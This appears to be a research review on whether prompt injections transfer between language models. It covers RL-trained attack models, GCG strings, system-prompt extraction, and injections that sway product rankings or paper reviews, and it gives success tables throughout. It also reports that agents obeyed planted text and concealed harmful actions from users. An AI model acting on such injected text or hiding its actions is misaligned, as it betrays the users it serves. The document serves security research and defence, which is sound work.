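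Their reading of individual attacks suggests that such strings would have worked poorly. Injections that claimed authority over the user's task often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt, but GPT-5 mostly ignored them. The injections that did work on GPT-5 tended to look like an ordinary part of the material it was processing. This matters for instruction hierarchies because a model that has learned to disregard false claims of authority can still be misled by text that makes no such claim and merely seems relevant to the user's request.

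TAP's results on GPT-5 also depended on which model wrote the attacks. Universal TAP reached only 0.4% when GPT-5-mini wrote them instead of GPT-5. The judge that guided the search was also unreliable, since only 29.4% of the attacks it passed on GPT-5 worked. The 4.7% is therefore the result of one particular search, and we can infer little from it about the most a determined attacker could achieve. Success also varied by domain, and universal TAP strings never succeeded on GPT-5 in the travel tasks, which the search had not seen.

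### Clarifying questions

GPT-5 often responded to an injection by asking for more details instead of acting, even when the injection included an instruction not to. AgentDojo counts such a run as a failed attack because GPT-5 sent no email and transferred no money. This protects the user as long as someone reads the question and recognizes that the request didn't come from the user.

This result is less reassuring for the instruction hierarchy, because Hofer notes in the thesis that in some of these cases GPT-5 was already following the injected instruction when it stopped to ask. It had treated text from a tool as instructions, which hierarchy training is supposed to prevent, and the injection had no consequences only because GPT-5 tends to check details. A success rate based on completed actions misses such violations. Neither the thesis nor the paper gives a count of these cases, and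 the thesis describes them in its discussion of TAP, so it is unclear whether the transferred GCG strings ever had the same effect.

The experiment cannot show how much hierarchy training contributed to GPT-5's resistance, because Hofer and colleagues had no version of GPT-5 without that training for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which a different company trained with its own methods, had similarly low rates. The closed models also differ from Qwen3-4B in size, general capability and safety training, and any of these differences could explain the low rates.

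## Injections written by attack models trained with reinforcement learning

Researchers can train a second language model to write injections by rewarding it whenever one works, whereas GCG searches for one string at a time. The training needs only the target's replies, so researchers can run it directly against a closed model. Some of the highest published success rates on closed models come from this method, but most are for the same model the attack model was trained against, so they are not evidence of transfer.

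### Learning from success and failure

The attack model receives a malicious task, such as sending a password to a stranger, and writes a group of candidate injections. Each candidate goes into material that the target reads. A program checks whether the target carried out the task, and the candidate's reward r is 1 or 0. The algorithms discussed here build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gives the i-th candidate an "advantage":

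Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely. If one of ten candidates succeeds, the mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the success gets an advantage of 3 and each failure gets −0.33. If all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the attack model learns nothing from them.

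A yes-or-no reward therefore gives very little signal when the target is robust. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give the probability that a group of K candidates contains both a success and a failure. If each candidate succeeds with probability s, it is

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

If an attack model generates ten candidate injections, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% when each has a 10% chance of success, but only 1% when each has a 0.1% chance. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng et al., 2026) found that when successes are rare, the attack model may also start repeating the few prompts that happened to work and stop exploring before it finds anything more general.

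*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, October 2025) reports that ordinary GRPO reached about 60% attack success on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, but stayed near zero on models with built-in defenses. The paper's attack, RL-Hammer, addresses this by training against two models at once, the intended target and an easier one that supplies early successes. AutoInject, the attack in *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, February 2026), adds a training signal from another language model, which judges which of two strings looks closer to working, so the attack model can learn even when both have failed.

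### What access the two attacks assume

RL-Hammer and AutoInject both query the target and observe whether it took the malicious action. RL-Hammer trains on a few hundred tasks, and the trained attack model then writes injections for new tasks. The settings that Wen and colleagues report for RL-Hammer imply about 99,000 queries to each target, and the researchers acknowledge that a provider might notice and ban the attacker. AutoInject works on one pair of user and malicious tasks at a time and uses at most 260 queries per pair.

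Chen and colleagues argue that RL-Hammer assumes too much access because it adds a weaker model to the target environment. This objection is not very convincing, since that model is Llama-3.1-8B, which attackers can run on their own computers. AutoInject's main results also rest on a demanding assumption, because its reward depends partly on whether the agent finished the user's task, which an outsider who plants text in an email would rarely know. Chen and colleagues say this assumption is realistic only when the attacker controls the test environment or a developer is testing its own model.

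### Success against the training target

RL-Hammer's best-known results, attack success rates of 98% on GPT-4o and 72% on GPT-5, come from training against those same models. For GPT-5, Wen and colleagues trained the attack model against GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini together. The 100 test cases were new to the attack model, so the results show that it could handle unfamiliar tasks, but the target was the same as in training.

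The test also favored the attacker, because it used InjecAgent, a benchmark that gives the agent only two tools, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's. On AgentDojo, which offers many more tools, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates understate the attack's effectiveness, because the two models completed the malicious tasks only 63% and 40% of the time, respectively, when the user asked for them directly.

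Wen and colleagues also trained RL-Hammer to write jailbreaks, which succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-4o and 97% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These results are easier to compare with the injection results than most, because the attack method and target models are the same. Most of the gap disappears if we treat 63% and 40% as the highest success rates the injections could have reached. The scoring still differs, because a classifier judged the jailbreaks while programmatic checks scored the injections.

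AutoInject's success rates on AgentDojo, again after optimizing against each target, were:

| Target | Best human-written template | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | 39.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking tasks only) | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |

The comparison favors AutoInject because it could use up to 260 queries on each pair of tasks, while a template is a single fixed text. Chen and colleagues also tested an attack model without the training or the feedback, keeping the best of many candidates. On the banking tasks, it succeeded on 90.5% of pairs with GPT-4.1-nano and 17.4% with GPT-5-nano, compared with 97.7% and 36.6% for the full method. Training mattered much more against GPT-5-nano, the harder target, but repeated attempts still explain a good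 part of the result there.

PISmith, which changes GRPO to learn more from rare successes, achieved higher success rates on GPT-5-nano. A single attempt succeeded 95% of the time on InjecAgent and 24% of the time on AgentDojo, which rose to 52% after training on a broader set of tasks. On GPT-4o-mini, which Yin, Geng and colleagues note was trained with an instruction hierarchy, PISmith succeeded 62% of the time on AgentDojo. So hierarchy training, at least in that early form, did not stop an attacker that could train against the model. The PISmith experiments test transfer to new tasks and datasets but not to new target models.

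### RL-Hammer's attack models on other targets

Wen and colleagues tested transfer by trying each attack model on targets it had not trained against. Each row in the table shows an attack model's training target, though all the attack models also trained against Llama-3.1-8B. The figures are percentage success rates on the same InjecAgent test, with bold marking results on models used in training.

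| Trained against | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 11 | 1 | 0 | 36 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | **98** | 7 | 1 | 0 | 38 | 56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | **92** | 0 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 | 63 | **29** | **72** | 6 | 17 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | **92** |
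| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 1 | 0 | **83** | 36 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 2 | 0 | 8 | **77** | 24 |

Attack models that were not trained against GPT-5 succeeded on it at most 1% of the time. Even the one that succeeded 92% of the time on GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same company, failed every time on GPT-5. We can therefore infer very little from the 72% about an attacker who cannot query GPT-5.

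Transfer between some other closed models was substantial. The attack model trained against GPT-4o succeeded 56% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a retained share of 57%, and the one trained against Gemini succeeded 63% of the time on GPT-4o. Plain requests worked at most 2% of the time on these closed models, so hardly any of this success came from the models simply following instructions in tool text. Sharing a developer does not seem to help transfer much, because the attack model trained against GPT-5-mini succeeded only 5% of the time on GPT-4o. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that attacks are mainly specific to a model family, which Hofer and colleagues concluded about GCG strings.

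The first two rows are the closest match to Hofer and colleagues' experiment because training used only open-weight models. Attacks developed on Llama alone almost never transferred, except to Claude 4 Sonnet. Those developed on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a Llama model trained to ignore injected instructions, transferred more often, succeeding 36% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 41% on GPT-4o-mini. Injections can therefore transfer from open to closed models, though neither attack model ever succeeded on GPT-5.

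Wen and colleagues found that an attack model tends to settle on one strategy for all goals, and that the strategy differs between training runs. One model put nearly the same wording around every malicious request, so that wording was in effect a universal string. Each row of the table apparently comes from a single attack model, so individual cells deserve some caution because a second run might have transferred quite differently.

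### AutoInject's transfer tests

Chen and colleagues developed strings on GPT-5-nano and tried them on other models without further optimization. GPT-5-nano is closed, so the results show transfer between closed models, not from open-weight models. An attacker would still need extensive access to one commercial model, though not to the final target.

They took strings from five pairs of banking tasks on which AutoInject had done well, and repeated the process with three random seeds, for 15 runs in all. One test kept the malicious goal fixed and varied the user's request across all 16 of AgentDojo's banking tasks. The other used eight pairs of user and malicious tasks, two from each of AgentDojo's four domains. RL-Hammer, also trained on GPT-5-nano, had three runs. Success rates were:

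| Target | Fixed goal, AutoInject | Fixed goal, RL-Hammer | Across tasks, AutoInject | Across tasks, RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 22.9% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 4.2% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 0.0% | 55.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano (source) | | | 10.0% | 25.0% |

In the test across tasks, AutoInject's strings worked better on all four targets than on the source model, GPT-5-nano. The retained share for Gemini 2.5 Flash would be 558%, which mostly reflects GPT-5-nano's robustness rather than how well the strings preserved their effect.

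The most puzzling result is the jump on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 1.7% (4 of 240 trials) in the fixed test to 55.8% (67 of 120) in the test across tasks. The choice of malicious goals probably explains most of the difference. Both banking pairs in the test across tasks use the same goal as the fixed test, which Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never carried out. If it resisted that goal equally well the second time, nearly all the 67 successes came from the other six pairs, where the success rate would have been above 70%. This is an inference, because Chen and colleagues do not give results for each pair. The difficulty of a goal also varies by model, since GPT-4o-mini carried out the fixed goal 45.0% of the time.

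Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the strings would work on Gemini 2.5 Flash in general. The 1.7% depends on a single goal, and the 55.8% depends on eight pairs, each of which accounts for 12.5 points. Running more seeds shows how much the strings vary but does not add tasks. If each pair counts as one observation, the margin of error on the 55.8% is about ±34 points. The paper's standard deviation of 14.1 points measures only the variation between runs.

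AutoInject adds its string to a fixed human-written template, and the transfer tests have no control that uses the template alone. The main text describes AgentDojo's plainest template, but an appendix shows a more elaborate one. Across all of AgentDojo, the plain template succeeded 0.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the elaborate one 23.6%. If Chen and colleagues used the elaborate template, a sizable part of the 55.8% could be due to the template rather than the optimized strings.

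The attack also kept the agent from completing user tasks. In the eight pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 50.0% of user tasks without an attack but only 6.7% with AutoInject's strings. The drop was smaller in the fixed-goal test, from 50.0% to 34.6%. Users are more likely to notice a problem when their task isn't done, although by then the agent may already have sent the email or the money. The drop does not by itself show that the agent obeyed the attacker, because injected text can stop this model from completing the user's task without making it carry out the attacker's. RL-Hammer's injections reduced the completion rate to 16.7% in the same test but never succeeded.

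AutoInject's lead over RL-Hammer is also less certain than it appears in the table. RL-Hammer had 3,900 training queries, about 4% of the number implied by the settings in its paper, and trained only on banking tasks. Its 25.0% on GPT-5-nano came entirely from the two banking pairs. AutoInject's five strings took fewer queries, at most 1,300 per seed, but they came from source pairs selected for their success.

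### Transfer to newer models

In 2026, Yin, Jin and colleagues trained RL-Hammer and PISmith against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. Every attack attempt failed, so neither method had any reward to learn from. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 partly on attacks from GPT-Red, the attack model described by Wallace and colleagues.

Yin, Jin and colleagues then trained one attack model in stages against increasingly robust targets, ending with GPT-5.6-Terra. They tested it, without further training, on other models using AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 injection cases involving shopping, GitHub and daily life. The overall rates include the GitHub cases used in training, so the table also gives the average for the other two domains, calculated from the published results.

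| Target | One attempt, all cases | One attempt, without GitHub | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra (last training target) | 18.3% | 13.2% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 8.7% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 14.2% | 10.0% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 4.6% | 21.8% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 3.0% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 67.0% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.9% | 0.5% | 7.3% |

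Before training, the same attack model had almost no success on the five targets from other model generations or companies, so the training produced an ability that transfers. This differs from replaying a string, because the attack model writes new text for each case. It is also told the user's exact request, which a real attacker may not know. Resistance varied widely between models, and GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models, resisted nearly every attack outside the GitHub cases.

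One month earlier, some of the same researchers were more pessimistic about such transfer. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) write that attack models trained by reinforcement learning "often generalize poorly to new target LLMs". RL-Hammer's results on GPT-5 fit this, but the staged attack model looks like an exception. For jailbreaks, *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trains attack models to work over several messages and finds that their success on new models "depends heavily on the training target".

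Wang and colleagues built a system that reuses a library of attack strategies against each new target model, querying the target about ten times per case. It succeeded on 53.3% of AgentDojo cases with GPT-5.1 and 40.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though these percentages could come from as few as 15 cases. Because the system queries its target, the rates reflect adaptation as well as transfer and are not comparable with Hofer and colleagues' results for unchanged GCG strings.

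## Strings optimized to expose system prompts, change rankings or sway reviews

Some optimized injections are designed to make a model recite its system prompt, move a product up a list, praise a paper or spend time on an irrelevant puzzle, rather than produce harmful content or one exact tool call. These injections might transfer more easily, because a model can often meet such goals in many ways and may have no rule against them. But a product description can change how a model ranks products without making it disobey anyone, so some of these experiments provide little evidence about whether injections can override an operator's instructions.

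### System-prompt extraction

Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, searched for strings that make an application reveal its system prompt. The attacker doesn't know the prompt, so the search can't aim for its exact words. PLeak uses a collection of sample prompts instead. For a sample s of length nₛ tokens, it raises the probability that the source model repeats s after reading s followed by the attack string x. Over all the samples, it maximizes

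Σ (1/nₛ) log P(s | s, x)

The result is a universal string that triggers copying regardless of what the prompt contains. So an attacker who can't optimize for the digits of an unknown PIN may still be able to optimize for reciting the text around it.

Strings optimized on Llama-2-7B to expose system prompts transferred almost perfectly to other small open models. They extracted the full prompt 99% of the time on Llama-2-7B, 92% on GPT-J, 95% on Falcon and 100% on OPT. GPT-J and OPT were not trained to refuse requests, which probably helped the strings transfer.

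Hui and colleagues then sent four strings optimized on Llama-2 to 50 applications on Poe, a platform that hosts chatbots built on several companies' models. By combining the replies to all four, they reconstructed 68% of the system prompts exactly. The rate was 42% with a single string, 20% with the best hand-written queries, and 8% with a version of GCG adapted to the same goal.

These figures may overstate transfer because nobody outside Poe knew which model each application used. ChatGPT, Google's PaLM 2 and Llama 2 were all possible, so some applications may have run the source model or a close relative. PLeak also disguises the leaked text so that output filters miss it. The success rate was 72% when counting any reply that contained the whole prompt, and Hui and colleagues credit the disguise with about 50 percentage points of that. The remaining 22 points or so are no better than the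 24% that hand-written queries achieved by the same measure, so the optimized tokens may have contributed much less on Poe than the overall success rate suggests.

It is also unclear whether the strings overrode any rule. Hui and colleagues chose applications with public system prompts so that they could check the results, and they report no secrecy instructions in those prompts. They found the same performance on a private prompt in their own application, but it was private because of a platform setting, not an instruction to the model. They came closest to testing a rule in simulated applications on open models, where they added an instruction to ignore attempts at prompt leaking. PLeak still succeeded 90.6% of the time, while no other method exceeded 24.4%. According to Hui and colleagues, the model treated the instruction as more text to repeat. PLeak did override a developer's rule in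 this test, but on open models that predate the instruction hierarchy.

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes the system prompts of deployed applications as still often recoverable. Attackers can recover them without a transferred string. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites an attack whose average success rate rose from 17.7% to 86.2% when it continued over several conversation turns. OpenAI has added secrecy to its hierarchy training since the Poe results, so those results are a poor guide to current models.

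### Early attacks on public assistants

*Neural Exec* (2024) adapted GCG to look for universal strings that make a model drop the application's task and carry out an injected request. Strings developed on four open models succeeded on those models 91% of the time on average. This figure counts replies in which the model did both tasks as successes.

Transfer was much weaker, even between open models. A string optimized on OpenChat-3.5 did worse than the best hand-written injection on two of the three other models. Strings that kept the form of a hand-written injection transferred better. Strings also seemed to transfer better between related models, since one optimized on Mistral-7B still outperformed hand-written injections on five fine-tuned versions of that model.

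The paper's demonstration on a real product, the chat service HuggingChat, used Mixtral-8x7B, which was also the source model, so it did not test transfer to an unfamiliar model. The same injection worked on the service's other chat models, including Llama-2-70B, but this was a single example and those models were open too. The attack replaced the task the application had set, which is a failure to separate instructions from data. However, the paper describes no rule telling the models to ignore instructions in the text they were processing.

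In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked commercial assistants with text that looked like gibberish. It made Mistral's LeChat and the Chinese assistant ChatGLM collect users' personal information and send it to the attacker, as Cluley (2024) explains in *AI chatbots can be tricked by hackers into stealing your data*. The companies behind both assistants also publish open-weight models, so an attacker could plausibly have optimized the text on a model closely related to the target. Success against such a target is weaker evidence of transfer than success against an unrelated closed model.

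According to Willison (2024), in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, Mistral later restricted the display of images in LeChat, which closed the route the data had taken. If the attack now fails on LeChat, this interface change may be the reason, rather than any resistance in the model. The assistants did something their users had not asked for, but neither Cluley nor Willison describes an operator's rule that the injected text had to override.

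### Product rankings

Online shops can use a language model to put search results in order. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, added up to 30 optimized tokens to one product's description to move it up the list. Their search used gradients, like GCG, but also rewarded fluent text. They optimized the additions on Llama-3.1-8B, tried them on other models, and averaged the product's rank over ten runs with the list shuffled each time. With ten products, the average rank without any manipulation should be about 5.5. For cameras, the category in the transfer test, the results were:

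| Model | Average rank | Places gained relative to 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (source) | 3.37 | 2.13 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.32 | 2.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.49 | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.92 | 1.58 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.76 | −0.26 |

The additions kept roughly three quarters or more of their effect on all the open models and had no visible effect on GPT-5.1. Xing and colleagues write that such text retains "*partial* effectiveness" on closed models, because their method did slightly better than an older one, which averaged 5.95. The relevant baseline is no attack at all, but they did not run GPT-5.1 without the added text. In a control on Llama-3.1-8B, text optimized only for fluency, not rank, produced an average of 5.81 across all product categories. The result on GPT-5.1 is therefore about what we would expect from text that has no effect.

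Unlike Hofer and colleagues' study of GCG strings, this experiment includes a small open model from another maker. The ranking text transferred from Llama to Mistral and DeepSeek with little loss, so a change of model family was not enough to stop it. Its failure on GPT-5.1 therefore seems more likely to come from that model's general capability or training. But fluent product copy may transfer between families more easily than gibberish, so a change of family could still stop GCG strings.

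A ranking model is supposed to use product descriptions, so using the added text broke no developer rule. Much of that text was ordinary sales copy, and one example claimed that a book had won a major prize. A model that ranks a product higher because of a false claim has made an error of judgment, but it has not followed an instruction from the wrong source.

### Reviews of scientific papers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, hid injections in 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and asked language models to review them on a scale of 1 to 10. A language model rewrote each injection up to three times, using the review it had received, so the method resembles TAP more than GCG. Zhou and colleagues then tried the best injections from each source model on the other reviewers. The table gives the increase in score over the clean paper, with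 bold for results on the source model itself:

| Reviewer | Clean score | Injections from DeepSeek-Chat | From Gemini 2.5 Pro | From GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | **+2.94** | +2.78 | +2.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | +1.79 | **+2.97** | +2.09 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | +0.15 | +1.04 | **+2.23** |

(The paper prints 2.19 instead of 2.09 for GPT-5's injections on Gemini, which does not match its own scores.)

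Injections written by DeepSeek kept about 5% of their effect when used on GPT-5, while those written by Gemini kept 35%. The true loss may be smaller or larger, because both models' own reviews had already reached the maximum score of 10. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to style. DeepSeek's injections were mostly blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions, while Gemini's often addressed the reviewer as someone who already admired the paper.

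Hand-written injections support this explanation more cleanly. On GPT-5, a sentence that addressed the reviewer as a language model and urged it to recommend acceptance raised the score by 0.82. When a similar sentence followed an overt command, the gain was only 0.20, so the command seems to have made GPT-5 more resistant. However, style can't be the whole explanation, because the injections GPT-5 wrote were mostly overt claims of authority, and they worked better on GPT-5 than the role-play injections Gemini wrote. GPT-5's injections had the advantage of feedback from its own reviews.

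The reviewers' instructions contained scoring criteria but no rule against obeying text in the paper. An honest reviewer should ignore a demand for praise, so a reviewer that gives in to one has failed at the task, but it hasn't always ranked its instructions incorrectly. In one published trace, GPT-5 described the injected recommendation as the user's wish and gave the paper an 8, compared with an average of 5 without the injection. It had attributed the paper's text to the user, and ranking users above documents doesn't help when a model makes that mistake.

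Zhou and colleagues also told DeepSeek-Chat to look for manipulative text and not to follow it, which reduced the average score under attack from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the clean score. However, 25 of the 100 papers scored more than 1.5 points above their clean ratings, and injections written to avoid detection raised the average to 8.11. These injections did conflict with a developer's rule and sometimes succeeded, but the experiment didn't test transfer. It also combined the rule with a detection step, so the effect of the rule alone is unknown.

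### Slowing an agent down

The attack in *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) slows an agent down. An optimized string leads the agent to open a page that the attacker controls, which contains a problem that takes a great deal of reasoning. The agent then returns to the user's task and usually completes it correctly, but later and at higher cost. OTora only partly belongs with the open-ended goals above because its first step requires a particular tool call.

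In a simulated shopping task, the combined success rate, which requires both the visit and the detour, was 87% on the source model, Llama-3.1-70B. Without further optimization, it fell to 26% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 21% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, or 30% and 24% of the source model's rate. Both target models are old, and each setting used only 50 tasks, so the margin of error is about 11 or 12 points either way.

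Lack of access explains only part of the 66-point drop from 87% to 21%. When Li and colleagues optimized the attack directly against GPT-3.5 Turbo, using repeated queries, it succeeded 48% of the time, still 39 points below 87%. Some of that remaining gap reflects the loss of gradients, which were available only on the open model.

The strings were also closely fitted to individual tasks. On the source model, a string developed for one shopping task succeeded on only 31% of other shopping tasks. The success rate was also 31% when strings were transferred to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Moving to a closed model reduced the success rate little more than either of these changes did, so OTora's results are not good evidence that closed models are especially resistant.

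The puzzles transferred better than the strings that led to them. When the attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, it multiplied the agent's reasoning tokens by 4.8, compared with 5.1 when Li and colleagues optimized directly for that model. This fits the idea that an open-ended influence transfers more easily than an exact action, although the 4.8 figure includes only successful attacks.

Li and colleagues describe no developer rule against visiting outside pages or solving problems found there. The agent can do what both the user and the attacker want, as with the calendar entry that asks a model to email a stranger, but it still acts on text that has no authority to direct it.

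### What changes in the comparison with jailbreaks

On models from 2023, the gap between injections and jailbreaks is hard to establish. PLeak's 42% with a single string falls within the 29% to 47% that Zou and colleagues' suffix, optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco, achieved on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. But the disguise helped raise PLeak's result, and applications running Llama 2 may have too. OTora's 21% on GPT-3.5 Turbo is far below the roughly 82% that newer jailbreaks reached on the same model, but the jailbreaks' goal was easier to achieve.

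The results on newer models weaken the case that instruction-hierarchy training is the main reason for the low transfer rates. If GPT-5 resists GCG injections mainly because it has learned to rank instructions, then text that contains no instructions should get past that defense. Most of the ranking text contained no instructions. It transferred easily between open models but had no apparent effect on GPT-5.1, and hierarchy training is unlikely to be the reason. More capable models may be harder to sway with text tuned to a small one, which could also explain why the injections failed on GPT-5.

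None of the tests on GPT-5 or GPT-5.1 included an explicit operator rule against following the transferred string. The reviewer study shows that readable injections can influence GPT-5 after transfer when there is no such rule, and the best of them had an average effect of about one point out of ten. Testing the same injections with and without a rule would show how much of that influence an operator's instruction removes.

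## Human-written injections replayed across fifteen models

Human-written attacks are a useful control for machine-made strings. A GCG string from a Qwen model may fail on Claude because it is mostly gibberish tuned to another model. If readable attacks also fail to transfer, at least part of the barrier must lie in the target. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a public competition that allows this comparison. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., March 2026) reports the results of replaying 2,679 of the competition's successful attacks on fifteen models.

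### How the competition worked

Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. In the 41 scenarios, agents called tools, worked on code or operated a computer through its screen. Participants controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as a product review or a comment in a code file. They could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which real attackers seldom do.

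In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent took the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final reply hid this from the user. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The second test, concealment, makes these rates look low beside AgentDojo's, which count only actions. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply met the concealment criteria only 23.7% of the time, so it must have taken the action in roughly 2% of attempts, compared with about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

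### The transfer matrix

For the replay, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. They ran each attack once on the original 13 models and on two more, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that answers without reasoning first. They left out the attacks on computer-use agents for models that cannot process images. The results form a matrix with a row for each source model and a column for each target, where each cell gives the share of attacks sampled from the source model that worked on the target.

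| Source model | Attacks replayed | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The Qwen row is the closest match to Hofer and colleagues' experiment, in which GCG strings from Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. Readable attacks from a much larger Qwen model did no better on Sonnet 4.5, so the GCG strings might have failed even if they had been readable. Sonnet 4.5 seems to resist most attacks that work on Qwen models, whether a person or an algorithm wrote them. The 0% and 1% rates exclude cases in which Claude took the harmful action but told the user about it.

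On Gemini, by contrast, the human-written attacks worked far more often than the machine-made ones. Of all the replayed attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Hofer and colleagues' strings worked 1.9% to 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models and tasks differ, and people had developed some of the replayed attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that being machine-made made the strings less effective against Gemini.

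The 95 Qwen attacks that Hofer and colleagues cited as failing on closed models are weaker evidence of a gap between Qwen and those models than they seem. Dziemian and colleagues chose to publish these 95 because they had not transferred and so were safe to release. If they are the only ones among the 276 replayed Qwen attacks that failed to transfer, about two thirds of the attacks worked on at least one closed model.

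The top row shows that transferred text can work against every other model in the set. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more general weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the pattern as transfer from robust to less robust models "but not the other way around". This slightly overstates the pattern, since a few attacks from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 did work on Opus 4.5.

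Dziemian (2026) concludes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that an attacker who cracks the most robust model will probably crack everything. That seems right for an attacker who has several attacks that work on that model. A single attack is less dependable, because it failed more often than it worked on the most resistant of the other models. Such attacks are also hard to find, since about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 produced only around 60 successes.

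Model family appears to matter less than robustness. Sonnet 4.5 was the only other model whose attacks exceeded 10% on Opus 4.5. Their common developer alone doesn't seem enough to explain this, because attacks from Claude Haiku 4.5, which has the same developer, stayed at or below 10%.

### Why the matrix exaggerates the contrast

The rows of the matrix cover different sets of scenarios. People successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, so the 44 Opus 4.5 attacks cover a small part of the competition. The 276 Qwen attacks, at no more than nine per scenario, cover at least 31 scenarios. Scenarios in which even Opus 4.5 failed were probably hard for other models too, whatever the attack. Some of the 44–81% may therefore be due to the scenarios rather than to the attacks.

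Participants could also reuse a successful attack on the next model, which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge may inflate transfer. An attack that eventually beat Opus 4.5 may already have worked on several easier models, in which case it would be expected to work on them again in the replay.

There were also fewer independent attacks than the totals suggest. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person submitted 63 nearly identical attacks built on a single template, which together succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 might likewise be variations on a few ideas. Even if all 44 were independent, the margin of error on the 44% would be about 15 points either way.

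Luck also affected which attacks entered the replay, since each needed to work only once. Many failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the model where each had first succeeded. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The retained share could therefore exceed 100% here, as it did with AutoInject's strings.

A target's overall attack success rate depends heavily on which models the attacks came from. Five of the more vulnerable models supplied 54% of the replayed attacks and Opus 4.5 supplied under 2%, so the overall rate mostly measures resistance to attacks that had beaten weak models. It also includes attacks replayed on the same model they came from. Opus 4.5's overall rate was 2.5%, or about 67 successes, of which at least 22 must have been attacks that had already succeeded on it. Attacks from other models succeeded on it at most 1.7% of the time.

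### Two Gemini models and Meta-SecAlign

The same correction matters for Gemini. The 45% attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro includes results from 344 attacks that people had developed on that model, more than for any other. The 16% rate on Gemini 3 Pro includes none, because it was not in the competition. Even if all 344 worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the other attacks would have succeeded about 37% of the time, still more than twice the rate on Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model was more resistant to these attacks.

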